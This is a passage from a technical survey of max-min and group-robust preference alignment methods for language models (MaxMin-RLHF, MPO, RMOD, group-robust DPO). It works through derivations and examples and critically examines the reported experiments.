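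$$J_u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_u(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$$

The proof drops the first term, which is valid for one group because the term doesn't depend on the policy. When there are several groups, the adversary chooses the group u, and the term affects that choice unless its average is the same for every group. The lemma therefore needs an unstated normalization, such as subtracting β log Z_u(x) from each group's rewards. Wang and colleagues' shift, described earlier, makes these averages equal. The problem then becomes minimizing the largest alignment gap, β KL(π‖π_u*), which is a form of regret that includes the KL penalty.

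Even with this normalization, the lemma fails because of a later step in its proof. The worst-off group is now the one with the highest E_π[−log π_u*(y|x)], where the responses are sampled from the max-min policy π. The proof replaces this quantity with the entropy of π_u*, which averages over responses sampled from π_u* instead.

Suppose three groups' best policies choose response A over response B 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, with β = 1. After the normalization, the max-min policy chooses each response half the time. The first two groups each have an alignment gap of 0.51, and the third has none because the max-min policy is the same as its own best policy. But the third group has the highest entropy, 0.69 versus 0.33 for the others, so by the lemma the best-served group would be the worst off. Training for the group with the highest entropy would often mean training for people who are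 nearly indifferent or whose labels are noisy.

Mukherjee and colleagues also remark that their results still hold if one shifts the value functions by a fixed bias vector, as earlier work on a single reward did. Such a shift can change which group is worst off because it generally changes each group's value by a different amount, but it can't change any group's entropy.

### The cost of identifying the worst-off group

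The lemma matters for Theorem 4.2, which says how many comparisons are enough for SharedRep-RLHF to come within ε of the best max-min value with high probability. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

$$N \approx \max\left\{\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\;\; \psi\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{Y}|+2}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^{4}\right\}$$

The first quantity is the usual one for RLHF with one reward. C depends on the number of features and on how well the data cover the best policy's responses. The second comes from having to find the worst-off group. Δ_min is the difference in entropy between that group's best policy and the closest other group's, |𝒴| is the number of possible responses, and ψ grows as β shrinks or as the data cover the groups' preferred responses less well.

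Halving the entropy gap multiplies the second quantity by about 16. This quantity is also very large for language models. For responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, log|𝒴| is about 1,080, so even with an entropy gap of 10, the fraction raised to the fourth power, (1,080/10)⁴, is about 140 million. The bound gives a sufficient number of comparisons, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

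A more basic problem is that the proof relies on Lemma 4.1. The proof shows that with this much data, each group's estimated entropy is within half of Δ_min of the true value, so the group with the highest estimated entropy also has the highest true entropy. The lemma is needed to conclude that this group has the lowest reward. Without it, a developer could rank the entropies perfectly and still train for the wrong group. The experiments avoid this problem because the algorithm selects the group by its estimated reward.

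Max-min training doesn't require identifying a single worst-off group, and often there isn't one, because groups with positive weight have equal rewards at the solution. If every group's estimated reward is within ε of the truth for every policy, the estimated minimum is too, and the policy that maximizes it has a true minimum within 2ε of the best possible. Confusing two nearly tied groups therefore does little harm. However, this bound requires accurate reward levels, which more pairwise comparisons can't provide.

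## Optimizing a policy for the lowest reward

A developer who has comparable reward models for all the groups or objectives can apply the max-min rule in three ways. The developer can train a policy by reinforcement learning on whichever reward is currently lowest, train a separate policy for each reward and then mix them, or leave the language model unchanged and choose among candidate passages while it writes. The first two methods lead to the same policy in theory if the rewards are the same. However, the methods rely on different approximations in practice, and they differ in how much a developer has to redo when the groups change.

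### Training on whichever reward is lowest

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues cluster the annotators and fit a reward model to each cluster. At each iteration, they estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy, then take one PPO step, with the usual KL penalty, to raise the reward of the group with the lowest estimate.

The minimum is the worst-off group's reward, so the quickest way to raise it is to train for that group. This may lower another group's reward until it becomes the lowest, so the target can alternate between groups. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, response A has rewards of (1, 0) and response B has rewards of (0, 0.8). The reference policy gives A and B equally often, so the groups' average rewards start at 0.5 and 0.4, and the loop trains for group two by making B more likely. Once the probability of A falls below 0.444, group one has the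 lower reward, and the loop trains for group one instead. The policy then hovers around the point where both groups get 0.444.

The policy stays there only if the pushes in the two directions cancel out over time. With small steps, this happens when group one gets about 43% of the steps and group two gets 57%. These shares match the example's worst-case weights, 0.432 and 0.568, although the loop never calculates the weights.

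The steps do have to be small. If the loop trained the policy to convergence for one group before checking again, it would swing between almost always giving A and almost always giving B, and the group with the last turn would get nearly everything. PPO limits how far the policy moves in one update, but even so the final policy may lean toward the group that had the last few turns. PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards, and each switch changes what that network should predict. This may contribute to the instability that Wang and colleagues associate with training on competing objectives. (Some methods for federated training avoid abrupt switches by adjusting the groups' weights gradually.)

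The same reward may also remain the target throughout training. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the max-min policy depends largely on that reward. When they ran MaxMin-RLHF themselves, they therefore rescaled each reward using its mean and standard deviation.

Son and colleagues describe a variant that finds the lowest reward separately for each prompt. It uses group relative policy optimization, an alternative to PPO that doesn't need the second network. For each prompt, the algorithm samples several responses, finds the reward model with the lowest average score on them, and makes responses that score above this average more likely. Subtracting the average from each score cancels any arbitrary constant in that reward model's scores, but the constant has already influenced which reward model had the lowest average.

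#### Results with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

In the GPT-2 experiment with film reviews, the loop satisfied both the majority, who wanted positive reviews, and the minority, who wanted short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues scored the reviews by sentiment and length, the qualities that determined the simulated preferences, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the groups barely conflicted, so the experiment shows only that the loop can satisfy a preference that is neglected when preferences are pooled, not how it handles groups that want opposite things.

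The larger experiment, with Tulu2-7B, used the three pairs of simulated groups from the clustering test. In the first pair, one group wanted answers suited to elementary school students and the other wanted answers suited to PhD students. In the second, one wanted concise answers and the other very informative ones. In the third, one wanted friendly, humorous answers and the other unfriendly ones. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, chose a trained policy's answer over the original Tulu2-7B's. The ratios compare the number of users in the first group of each pair to the number in the second.

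| Training | Elementary | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| One reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

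The PhD group's win rate is 60.00% with max-min training and 45.08% with one reward trained on 10:1 data. This comparison changes both the training rule and the data. According to the setup description, the max-min reward models learned from 60 users, 30 from each group, so the comparable baseline is one reward trained on 1:1 data. Against that baseline, the PhD group gains 8.0 percentage points and the other five groups gain between 0.8 and 2.9.

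The table has no results for max-min training on skewed data, the case the method is meant for. With 60 users, a 10:1 ratio would leave only five or six in the minority, and the clustering step would have to find them before max-min training could help them.

The evaluation used just 50 prompts. A win rate near 55% on 50 comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points, so even the PhD group's gain could be due to chance. (Many of the reported rates, such as 51.97%, aren't multiples of 1%, so they can't come from exactly 50 judgments with ties counted as half.) All six groups did better than with the 1:1 baseline, which is somewhat more persuasive, but the two groups in each pair share a policy, so these aren't six independent tests.

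GPT-4 provided both the training preferences and the final judgments, using the same instructions. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned to produce what GPT-4 rates as understandable to an elementary school student, which may differ from what actual students understand.

The gains may reflect better writing in general as well as a fairer balance between groups. If two groups' judgments were exact opposites, every win with one would be a loss with the other, and their win rates would add up to 100%. The elementary and PhD groups' win rates add up to 117.5% with max-min training and 108% with one reward on 1:1 data. GPT-4 must therefore have preferred some of the max-min policy's responses when judging for both groups.

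### Mixing policies after training

Wang and colleagues call their alternative mixing preference optimization (MPO). MPO uses the earlier result that the max-min policy is a weighted product of policies, each trained for one group, so a developer who has those policies only needs to find the weights.

The search starts from equal weights. At each step, the algorithm picks a prompt x, samples 40 responses y_1, …, y_40 from the reference policy, and calculates

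$$g_k = \sum_{j=1}^{40} a_j \log\frac{\pi_k(y_j|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j|x)}, \qquad a_j \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\pi_i(y_j|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j|x)}\right)^{w_i}$$

The a_j sum to one and reweight the sample from the reference policy to approximate a sample from the current mixture. The logarithm is DPO's implicit reward divided by β, so g_k estimates how well the mixture serves group k. The algorithm then multiplies each weight w_k by exp(−0.02 g_k) and rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight from groups that the mixture already serves well to the others. The algorithm returns the average of the weights over all steps.

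(The published pseudocode leaves out the division by π_ref in the product. Followed literally, it would give extra influence to responses that the reference policy already makes likely, and would generally find different weights.)

Generating text from the mixture takes another approximation. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, and mixing the next-token probabilities doesn't give the same result. Suppose two policies each begin with token a or token b equally often. After a, both always continue in the same way. After b, one policy chooses ending c 90% of the time, and the other chooses ending d 90% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture of whole responses begins with a 62.5% of the time, because it favors responses on which the policies agree. Mixing token by token gives a 50% of the time, because the first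 token's probabilities don't reflect the later disagreement.

#### What the MPO experiments measured

Wang and colleagues first tested the search on film reviews, with Llama 3.2-3B. They trained one policy for positive sentiment and one for brevity, and the search gave sentiment a weight of 0.386. This mixture did better on the penalized max-min objective than mixtures with sentiment weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the search found about the right weight. A policy trained on a single pooled reward neglected sentiment in this experiment, whereas in the GPT-2 experiment it neglected brevity.

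The main experiment used Qwen 2.5-7B with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as objectives. The table shows win rates against the reference policy, excluding ties, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. "Reward Soups" is an older method that averages the parameters of the three single-objective models, here with equal weights.

| Policy | β | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
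| Helpfulness only | 0.1 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Reward Soups | 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.5 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Reward Soups | 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both values of β. But at β = 0.1, all three combined policies were less helpful than the reference policy they started from. MPO improved on the reference policy for every objective only at β = 0.5.

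The comparison with Reward Soups doesn't isolate the effect of worst-case weights, because MPO also mixes the models' probabilities, while Reward Soups mixes their parameters. The learned weights were closer to equal at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1, yet MPO's lead in the minimum was larger at β = 0.5 (3.1 points compared with 1.5). This suggests that much of the advantage comes from mixing probabilities. An equal-weight mixture of probabilities would have been a better baseline.

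The result for MaxMin-RLHF is surprising because it also tries to maximize the minimum reward. At β = 0.5, its lowest win rate was below that of the policy trained only to be helpful. But MPO's policies came from DPO on three parts of a preference dataset, while MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models. Because the rewards and their scaling differed, even perfect optimization would have produced different policies, so the table doesn't show that mixing policies works better than reinforcement learning.

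At β = 0.5, the full mixture of three policies raised the helpfulness, harmlessness and humor rewards by 0.05, 0.18 and 0.19 standard deviations over the reference policy. These gains are small, particularly for helpfulness, but removing one policy at a time showed that all three mattered. Without the helpful policy, the helpfulness reward fell to 0.11 standard deviations below the reference policy, and the other two rewards fell similarly without their own policies.

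### Choosing text while the model writes

Son and colleagues' robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. It generates several possible continuations, scores them on each objective, and keeps one.

A reward model is little help in the middle of a response, because it scores finished text. The team therefore trains a value function for each objective, which predicts the final reward from the text so far:

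$$V_k(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\,\big|\,y_{\le t},\ \text{and the reference policy writes the rest}\big]$$

The training data are complete responses sampled from the reference policy and scored with the reward models. The value function learns to predict each response's final score from every point in the response. The experiments used a single network based on GPT-2 Large, with one output per objective. One pass through the training data took about eight hours on one A100 graphics processor.

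To generate a response, the algorithm samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each from the reference policy and scores them with the value functions. It starts from equal weights and adjusts them toward the worst case for these continuations. It then keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and repeats the process from there.

Suppose there are three candidate blocks and β = 0.1.

| Block | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Value with equal weights | Value with worst-case weights |
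| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Equal weights select the first block, which is very helpful but does poorly on harmlessness. The worst-case weights, about 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, select the second.

Keeping only the best block approximates the exact solution, which gives each block a probability and sometimes has to randomize, as in the earlier example of an agent with three actions. In such a case, RMOD would pick a block that leaves one objective at 0. Later blocks may compensate, because the value functions depend on what the model has already written. The values are also approximate, because they are estimated as if the reference policy will write the rest of the response, though RMOD will keep steering it.

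(As published, the weight update also multiplies each sampled block's contribution by the block's probability under the reference policy. Sampling already makes likely blocks appear more often, so this counts their probability twice.)

#### Win rates with two objectives

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. One test prompt asked the model about the ugliest part of its body. When the objectives were weighted equally, the response scored 1.88 for harmlessness but −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's response, which discussed beauty standards and suggested where to find support, scored 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness.

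Son and colleagues then had GPT-4o score responses to 1,024 prompts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and calculated worst-case win rates from the lower of each response's two scores.

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
| --- | --- |
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% |
| Block selection with equal weights | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with equal weights | 54.6% |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% |

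Using equal weights achieves nearly all of RMOD's improvement over the reference policy. The 1.5-point difference between the two is about one standard error for a single win rate on this many prompts, so it is weak evidence for the max-min rule. RMOD's lead over other methods was larger when measured by the reward models' scores, up to 20%.

The result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence about training methods in general, because the trained policy had probably drifted much too far from the reference policy. Its estimated KL divergence from the reference was 336, compared with at most 28 for RMOD.

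The team also used the reward models directly to select the best of 16 complete responses. Choosing the response with the highest minimum reward gave a worst-case win rate of only 52.6%, compared with 57.0% for the equally weighted sum. Choosing by helpfulness alone, which ignores harmlessness, gave 58.5%, close to RMOD's result.

Son and colleagues attribute the poor result to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model, since selecting by that model alone also did badly. GPT-4o's scores may also have differed from the reward models' scores on which objective was lowest. The reward models scored harmlessness lower than helpfulness, but if GPT-4o rated most of the responses as safe, its lower score would usually be for helpfulness, and selecting for helpfulness would win. A max-min method can optimize the wrong objective when its reward models are wrong about which one is lowest.

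Wang and colleagues used the same harmlessness model as one of the three in their MaxMin-RLHF baseline, so its flaws may also have contributed to that method's poor results.

#### Block length and speed

RMOD worked better when it selected among candidates more often. With 16 candidates per block, its worst-case reward was 1.27 for 16-token blocks and 0.80 for 256-token blocks, the maximum length of a response. With only four candidates per block, 16-token blocks still reached 0.95. Selecting block by block allows many more combinations than selecting among complete responses. In another test, very short blocks were less effective, possibly because the value functions can't predict how a few tokens will affect the final reward.

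RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as ordinary generation, which took 0.32 seconds. Block selection with equal weights took 3.14 seconds, so finding the worst-case weights adds less than 5%. Almost all the extra time goes to generating and scoring candidates that the algorithm then discards.

Son and colleagues distilled RMOD by having it answer 16,000 prompts and fine-tuning the original model to imitate the responses. The distilled policy generates text at the ordinary speed, and its win rate of 57.9% was 1.2 points below RMOD's. However, its balance between objectives is fixed, so changing the objectives requires generating new responses and fine-tuning again.

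#### From two objectives to ten

The experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, used five objectives. Safety had the lowest reward. RMOD improved it, whereas equal weights improved the others at its expense. With safety removed, the remaining four objectives rarely conflict, and RMOD scored higher than equal weights on all of them. This is odd because equal weights should give the highest average. Errors in the value functions or in the greedy choice of blocks must have affected the scores more than the difference between the two rules did.

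In the test with up to ten objectives, the model wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations. Each objective was a value such as autonomy, justice or compassion, and its reward was another model's estimate of how likely the comment was to support that value. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of objectives tested, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the number increased to ten.

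Son and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing more objectives. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because for any given policy, adding an objective can lower the minimum reward but never raise it. Some objectives were also particularly hard to satisfy. When the team added the objectives in reverse order, the worst-case reward was already lower with the first two. A developer who adds objectives freely therefore risks letting one very difficult or badly measured objective dominate the policy.

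### Newer decoding methods

*MATO* (2026) continues this work but gives the user more influence over the weights. For each preference, it keeps a running total of estimated rewards for the tokens written so far, whereas RMOD's value functions predict how the finished response will score. MATO then shifts weight toward preferences that have fallen behind. It also treats the weights as an adversary's choice, but it starts from weights that the user supplies and limits how far they can move, so someone who cares little about humor won't get jokes merely because humor has the lowest score.

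*MATO* says that solving the full max-min problem at every decoding step takes a lot of computation. Based on RMOD's timings, the added time seems to depend mainly on how often a method solves the problem. Solving it once every 16 tokens added little time.

In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar et al., 2026), the user sets all the weights. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of a response, and three add-on modules score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Swapping in an existing module takes 0.05 milliseconds and doesn't require retraining the main model. But the system generates only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the main model alone, a slowdown similar to RMOD's.

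Rescaling the scores also made a large difference in their experiments. Harmlessness scores varied about six times as much between candidates as honesty scores did, so with equal weights and no rescaling, honesty would have had about 9% of the influence instead of a third. Without rescaling, their combined measure of quality, safety and honesty fell from 0.741 to 0.524.

The rescaling sets each objective's average over the current candidates to zero. This removes arbitrary constants, as max-min requires, but it also hides how far behind an objective already is. A max-min method that used it would compare only the gains available in the next step.

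Even with rescaling, changing the weights had little effect on the output. The correlation between an objective's weight and its measured score was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Karmakar and colleagues didn't test worst-case weights, but choosing weights adversarially can protect an objective only if the weights change what the model writes.

### Costs when the groups change

The methods differ in when they use compute, so which one uses the least overall depends on how often the groups change and how much text the model will generate.

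| | MaxMin-RLHF | MPO | RMOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training before use | A reward model per group, then one policy by reinforcement learning | A policy per group, then the weights | A value function per objective |
| Cost of generating text | Same as one ordinary model | One model run per policy in the mixture | About ten times an ordinary model in the main experiment |
| To add a group | Train its reward model and rerun reinforcement learning | Train its policy and find new weights | Train its value function |
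| To remove a group | Rerun reinforcement learning | Find new weights | Drop its value function |
| To replace the base model | Rerun reinforcement learning | Retrain every policy | Retrain every value function |
| Where the minimum applies | All prompts together | All prompts together | Each block of text |

Wang and colleagues list multiple RLHF runs as a drawback of MaxMin-RLHF, but the published training loop needs only one run, in which every reward model scores the policy's responses. MPO needs a training run for each group, but those runs are independent and reusable, so adding a fourth group leaves the first three policies unchanged.

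MPO is most demanding when it generates text, because a mixture of three policies has to run all three for every token. Wang and colleagues list the memory this takes as a limitation. Memory use needn't triple, though, because they trained their policies as low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that can share one base model. A developer can also leave out any policy whose weight is close to zero, such as the humorous policy at β = 0.1.

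RMOD is the easiest to change but needs the most compute to run, so it suits experiments with different objectives better than a service with millions of users. A developer could use it to choose a set of objectives and then distill the result. Adding an objective may take more work than the table suggests if all the value functions share one network, as they did in the experiments.

When the rewards belong to groups of people, RMOD also solves a different problem from MaxMin-RLHF and MPO. It balances the groups' rewards within each block of every response, so it can't offset a group's low reward on one prompt with a higher reward on another, as those two methods can.

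## Group-robust direct preference optimization

The methods in the last section need a reward model, a policy or a value function for every group or objective. Ramesh and colleagues do without these. Their group-robust DPO trains one policy directly on comparisons that carry a group label, and gives the most weight to groups whose choices the policy predicts badly. (They abbreviate the name to GRPO. In group relative policy optimization, the better-known GRPO, a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt, not a set of people.)

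### Group distributionally robust optimization

The method adapts one that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts that work for most of the training data. In their Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, so a model can classify most images correctly by looking at the background. It then fails on waterbirds on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

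Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Minimizing the worst group's loss also protects against any change in the mix of groups, because no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst group. Training requires a group label for each example, but the model does not receive the label as input.

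On its own, group DRO clearly helped on only one of three datasets, Waterbirds. Large networks can fit every training example, which brings both the average loss and the worst group's loss close to zero and leaves group DRO little to improve. With the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group, but accuracy on new examples from that group was much lower. Group DRO did much better than ordinary training on all three datasets only when Sagawa and colleagues regularized the models more strongly to keep them from fitting every training example. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy in percent.

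| Dataset | Ordinary training, usual settings | Group DRO, usual settings | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair color in photographs) | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When a model can't fit all the data, ordinary training leaves most of the errors in the rare group, while group DRO spreads them across groups. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ordinary training's.

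Models also generalize worse on small groups. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

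A simpler approach gives each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size, though size is only one reason a group can do badly. Its worst-group accuracy came within six points of group DRO's on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training.

### The objective for preference data

Ramesh and colleagues replace the classifier's loss with the DPO loss. If D_g denotes the comparisons from group g, the objective is

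$$\min_\pi\; \max_{g}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_\pi\; \max_{\alpha\in\Delta}\; \sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\, L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

The right-hand side is again a contest between a policy and an adversary who picks weights α on the groups.

The DPO loss depends only on differences in implicit reward, so the arbitrary constants that cause problems for max-min over rewards cancel. But the loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how much its members like the responses, and noisy choices keep it above zero even when the predictions are perfect. If a group picks response A over response B 90% of the time, the lowest possible loss on that pair is 0.325. If it picks A 60% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.673. A policy that predicts both groups perfectly still has a higher loss for the second, so the adversary will keep putting weight on that group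 even though its loss can't be reduced further.

### One step of the algorithm

The algorithm starts with a weight for each group and repeats four operations. N is the total number of comparisons, and N_g is the number from group g.

1. Pick a group at random, with probability N_g/N, and then one of its comparisons.
2. Calculate the loss ℓ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight α_g by exp(η_α · (N/N_g) · ℓ), where η_α is a step size.
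3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the policy's parameters against the gradient of ℓ, by an amount proportional to (N/N_g) · α_g.

(The paper's description of the algorithm leaves out the minus sign in ℓ. Followed literally, it would take weight away from badly served groups and train the policy to prefer rejected responses.)

Suppose group one supplied 800 comparisons and group two supplied 200, both weights are 0.5, and η_α is 0.1. The algorithm draws a comparison from group two with a loss of 0.9. N/N_g is 5, so the algorithm multiplies group two's weight by e^(0.1 × 5 × 0.9) = e^0.45 ≈ 1.57, giving 0.784. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are 0.389 and 0.611. The algorithm then multiplies the gradient by 5 × 0.611, or about 3.1.

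A draw from group one with a loss of 0.3 would have changed the weights much less, raising group one's from 0.5 to 0.509. Draws from group one are four times as common as draws from group two, but the factor N/N_g exactly offsets this. If the average losses stay at 0.3 and 0.9, the logarithm of the unscaled weight rises by an average of 0.03 per step for group one and 0.09 for group two, whatever the groups' sizes.

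This rule is a multiplicative weights update. Before rescaling, a group's weight is its starting value times the exponential of the sum of its accumulated scaled losses, so the weights change gradually and reflect the whole of training. The MaxMin-RLHF loop instead trains only for the group that currently has the lowest reward. Sagawa and colleagues, whose algorithm has nearly the same form, consider gradual updates important for stability. They had seen instability in an earlier group DRO method that picked the worst group at every step.

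### When the algorithm converges

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the best possible by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10\,N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \ln K}{T}}$$

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks. Drawing every group equally often would replace N/min N_g with K, which is never larger, but the team found drawing in proportion to size more numerically stable.

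The theorem requires the loss to be convex in the parameters. This holds if a developer trains only the model's last layer and the reference policy is uniform, but not if training changes the whole network. The theorem also applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas the published algorithm returns the parameters from the last step. Finally, the theorem bounds the loss on the training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, this loss could be close to zero for a group even when the model did badly on new examples from that group.

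### Naming the group in the prompt

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity, such as a country's name, to the prompt, so the policy can give each group a different answer. Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers couldn't do this, and neither can the single policy that MaxMin-RLHF trains for all groups.

This removes the conflict between groups, at least in theory. In the earlier example, a majority with 80% of the data picks A 90% of the time and a minority picks A 10% of the time. The table shows the DPO loss of the best policy in each case.

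| | Loss, majority | Loss, minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group not in prompt, ordinary DPO | 0.406 | 1.242 |
| Group not in prompt, group-robust DPO | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Group in prompt, either method | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Without the label, the robust method can only make both groups' choices equally hard to predict, by treating A and B as equally good. With the label, each group's loss is as low as its choices allow, and both methods produce the same policy.

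Ramesh and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards in a lemma behind their Proposition 2 (3.2 in the conference version). They consider the policy that maximizes the lowest penalized reward of any group. As in the derivation of the worst-case weights, a group's penalized reward is a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and that group's own best policy. When the prompts name the group, one policy can match every group's best policy at once, so all the divergences are zero. No choice of weights can then improve matters. Ordinary training has the same solution, the exponential form given earlier, with x replaced by x_g, the prompt with the group's label attached. (It need not be the only robust solution, because the minimum doesn't change if a group above it gets somewhat less than its best.)

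Group-robust training therefore matters only because real training falls short of this ideal. The groups share one network, and if it has too little capacity to represent all their preferences, improving it for one group can make it worse for another. A large or easy group can dominate the early updates, and training may stop before the policy has learned a harder group's preferences. A small group may also have too few comparisons to reveal its preferences. Giving those comparisons extra weight is a limited remedy, because it adds no information and may lead the policy to memorize them. Sagawa and colleagues similarly found that weighting the groups has little effect when a network can fit every group perfectly.

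Naming the group doesn't guarantee equal results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested models trained to answer as members of particular American groups would. It found that, with the same training budget for each group, DPO improved the match between the model's answers and the group's more for Democrats than for Republicans and more for women than for men, on all four base models. The models also used some group labels more than others. After DPO, answers matched the named group better than the contrasting one by 0.268 for politics but only 0.072 for marital status.

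The training algorithm can also favor the majority when the prompt states what the user wants. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that group relative policy optimization can do this because of how it normalizes rewards.

A policy that depends on group labels needs them in use as well as in training. The developer must ask users which group they belong to or guess, and many users will belong to several groups or none. Group labels also don't help when members of the same group disagree. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on data containing conflicting preferences. During training, the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew for majority preferences, but it was negative and kept falling for minority preferences.

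*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2024) adapts a model to named groups without a worst-case objective. It adds a separate module that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples. This needs less data from each group but does not specifically help the group whose preferences it predicts worst.

### The squared-loss version

DPO has a weakness when each pair of responses appears only once. The data then contain a winner and a loser, as if everyone would always choose the winner, and the loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between them. The KL penalty can't stop this, and the policy may end up almost never giving the rejected response. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, sets a finite target for the gap instead. Ramesh and colleagues use its loss in a version they call GR-IPO:

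$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_g,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_g}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x_g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x_g)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The target is 5 when β = 0.1 and 50 when β = 0.01. The loss penalizes a gap above the target as much as one below it.

If the developer trains only the last layer and the reference policy is uniform, the best parameters for given group weights have an exact formula, as in weighted linear regression. The algorithm then alternates between updating the group weights from each group's loss and solving the regression, with no gradient steps.

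### Experiments with unequal sizes and unequal difficulty

Ramesh and colleagues first tested both versions on simulated choices among eight actions, with two groups, 300 comparisons and 20 random seeds. They compared group-robust training with ordinary DPO or IPO and with training that used fixed group weights inversely proportional to group size. They measured the highest validation loss of either group and the highest reward error, which is how much reward a group loses when the policy's top choice isn't the group's best action.

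| Difference between groups | How the team created it | Result for group-robust training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 20% and 80% of the data | Slightly better than inverse-size weights |
| Difficulty | One group compared very different actions, the other very similar ones | Better than ordinary training; inverse-size weights have no effect |
| Both | Both of the above | Clearly better than both alternatives |

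This is the pattern one would expect, since inverse-size weights can correct for size but not for difficulty.

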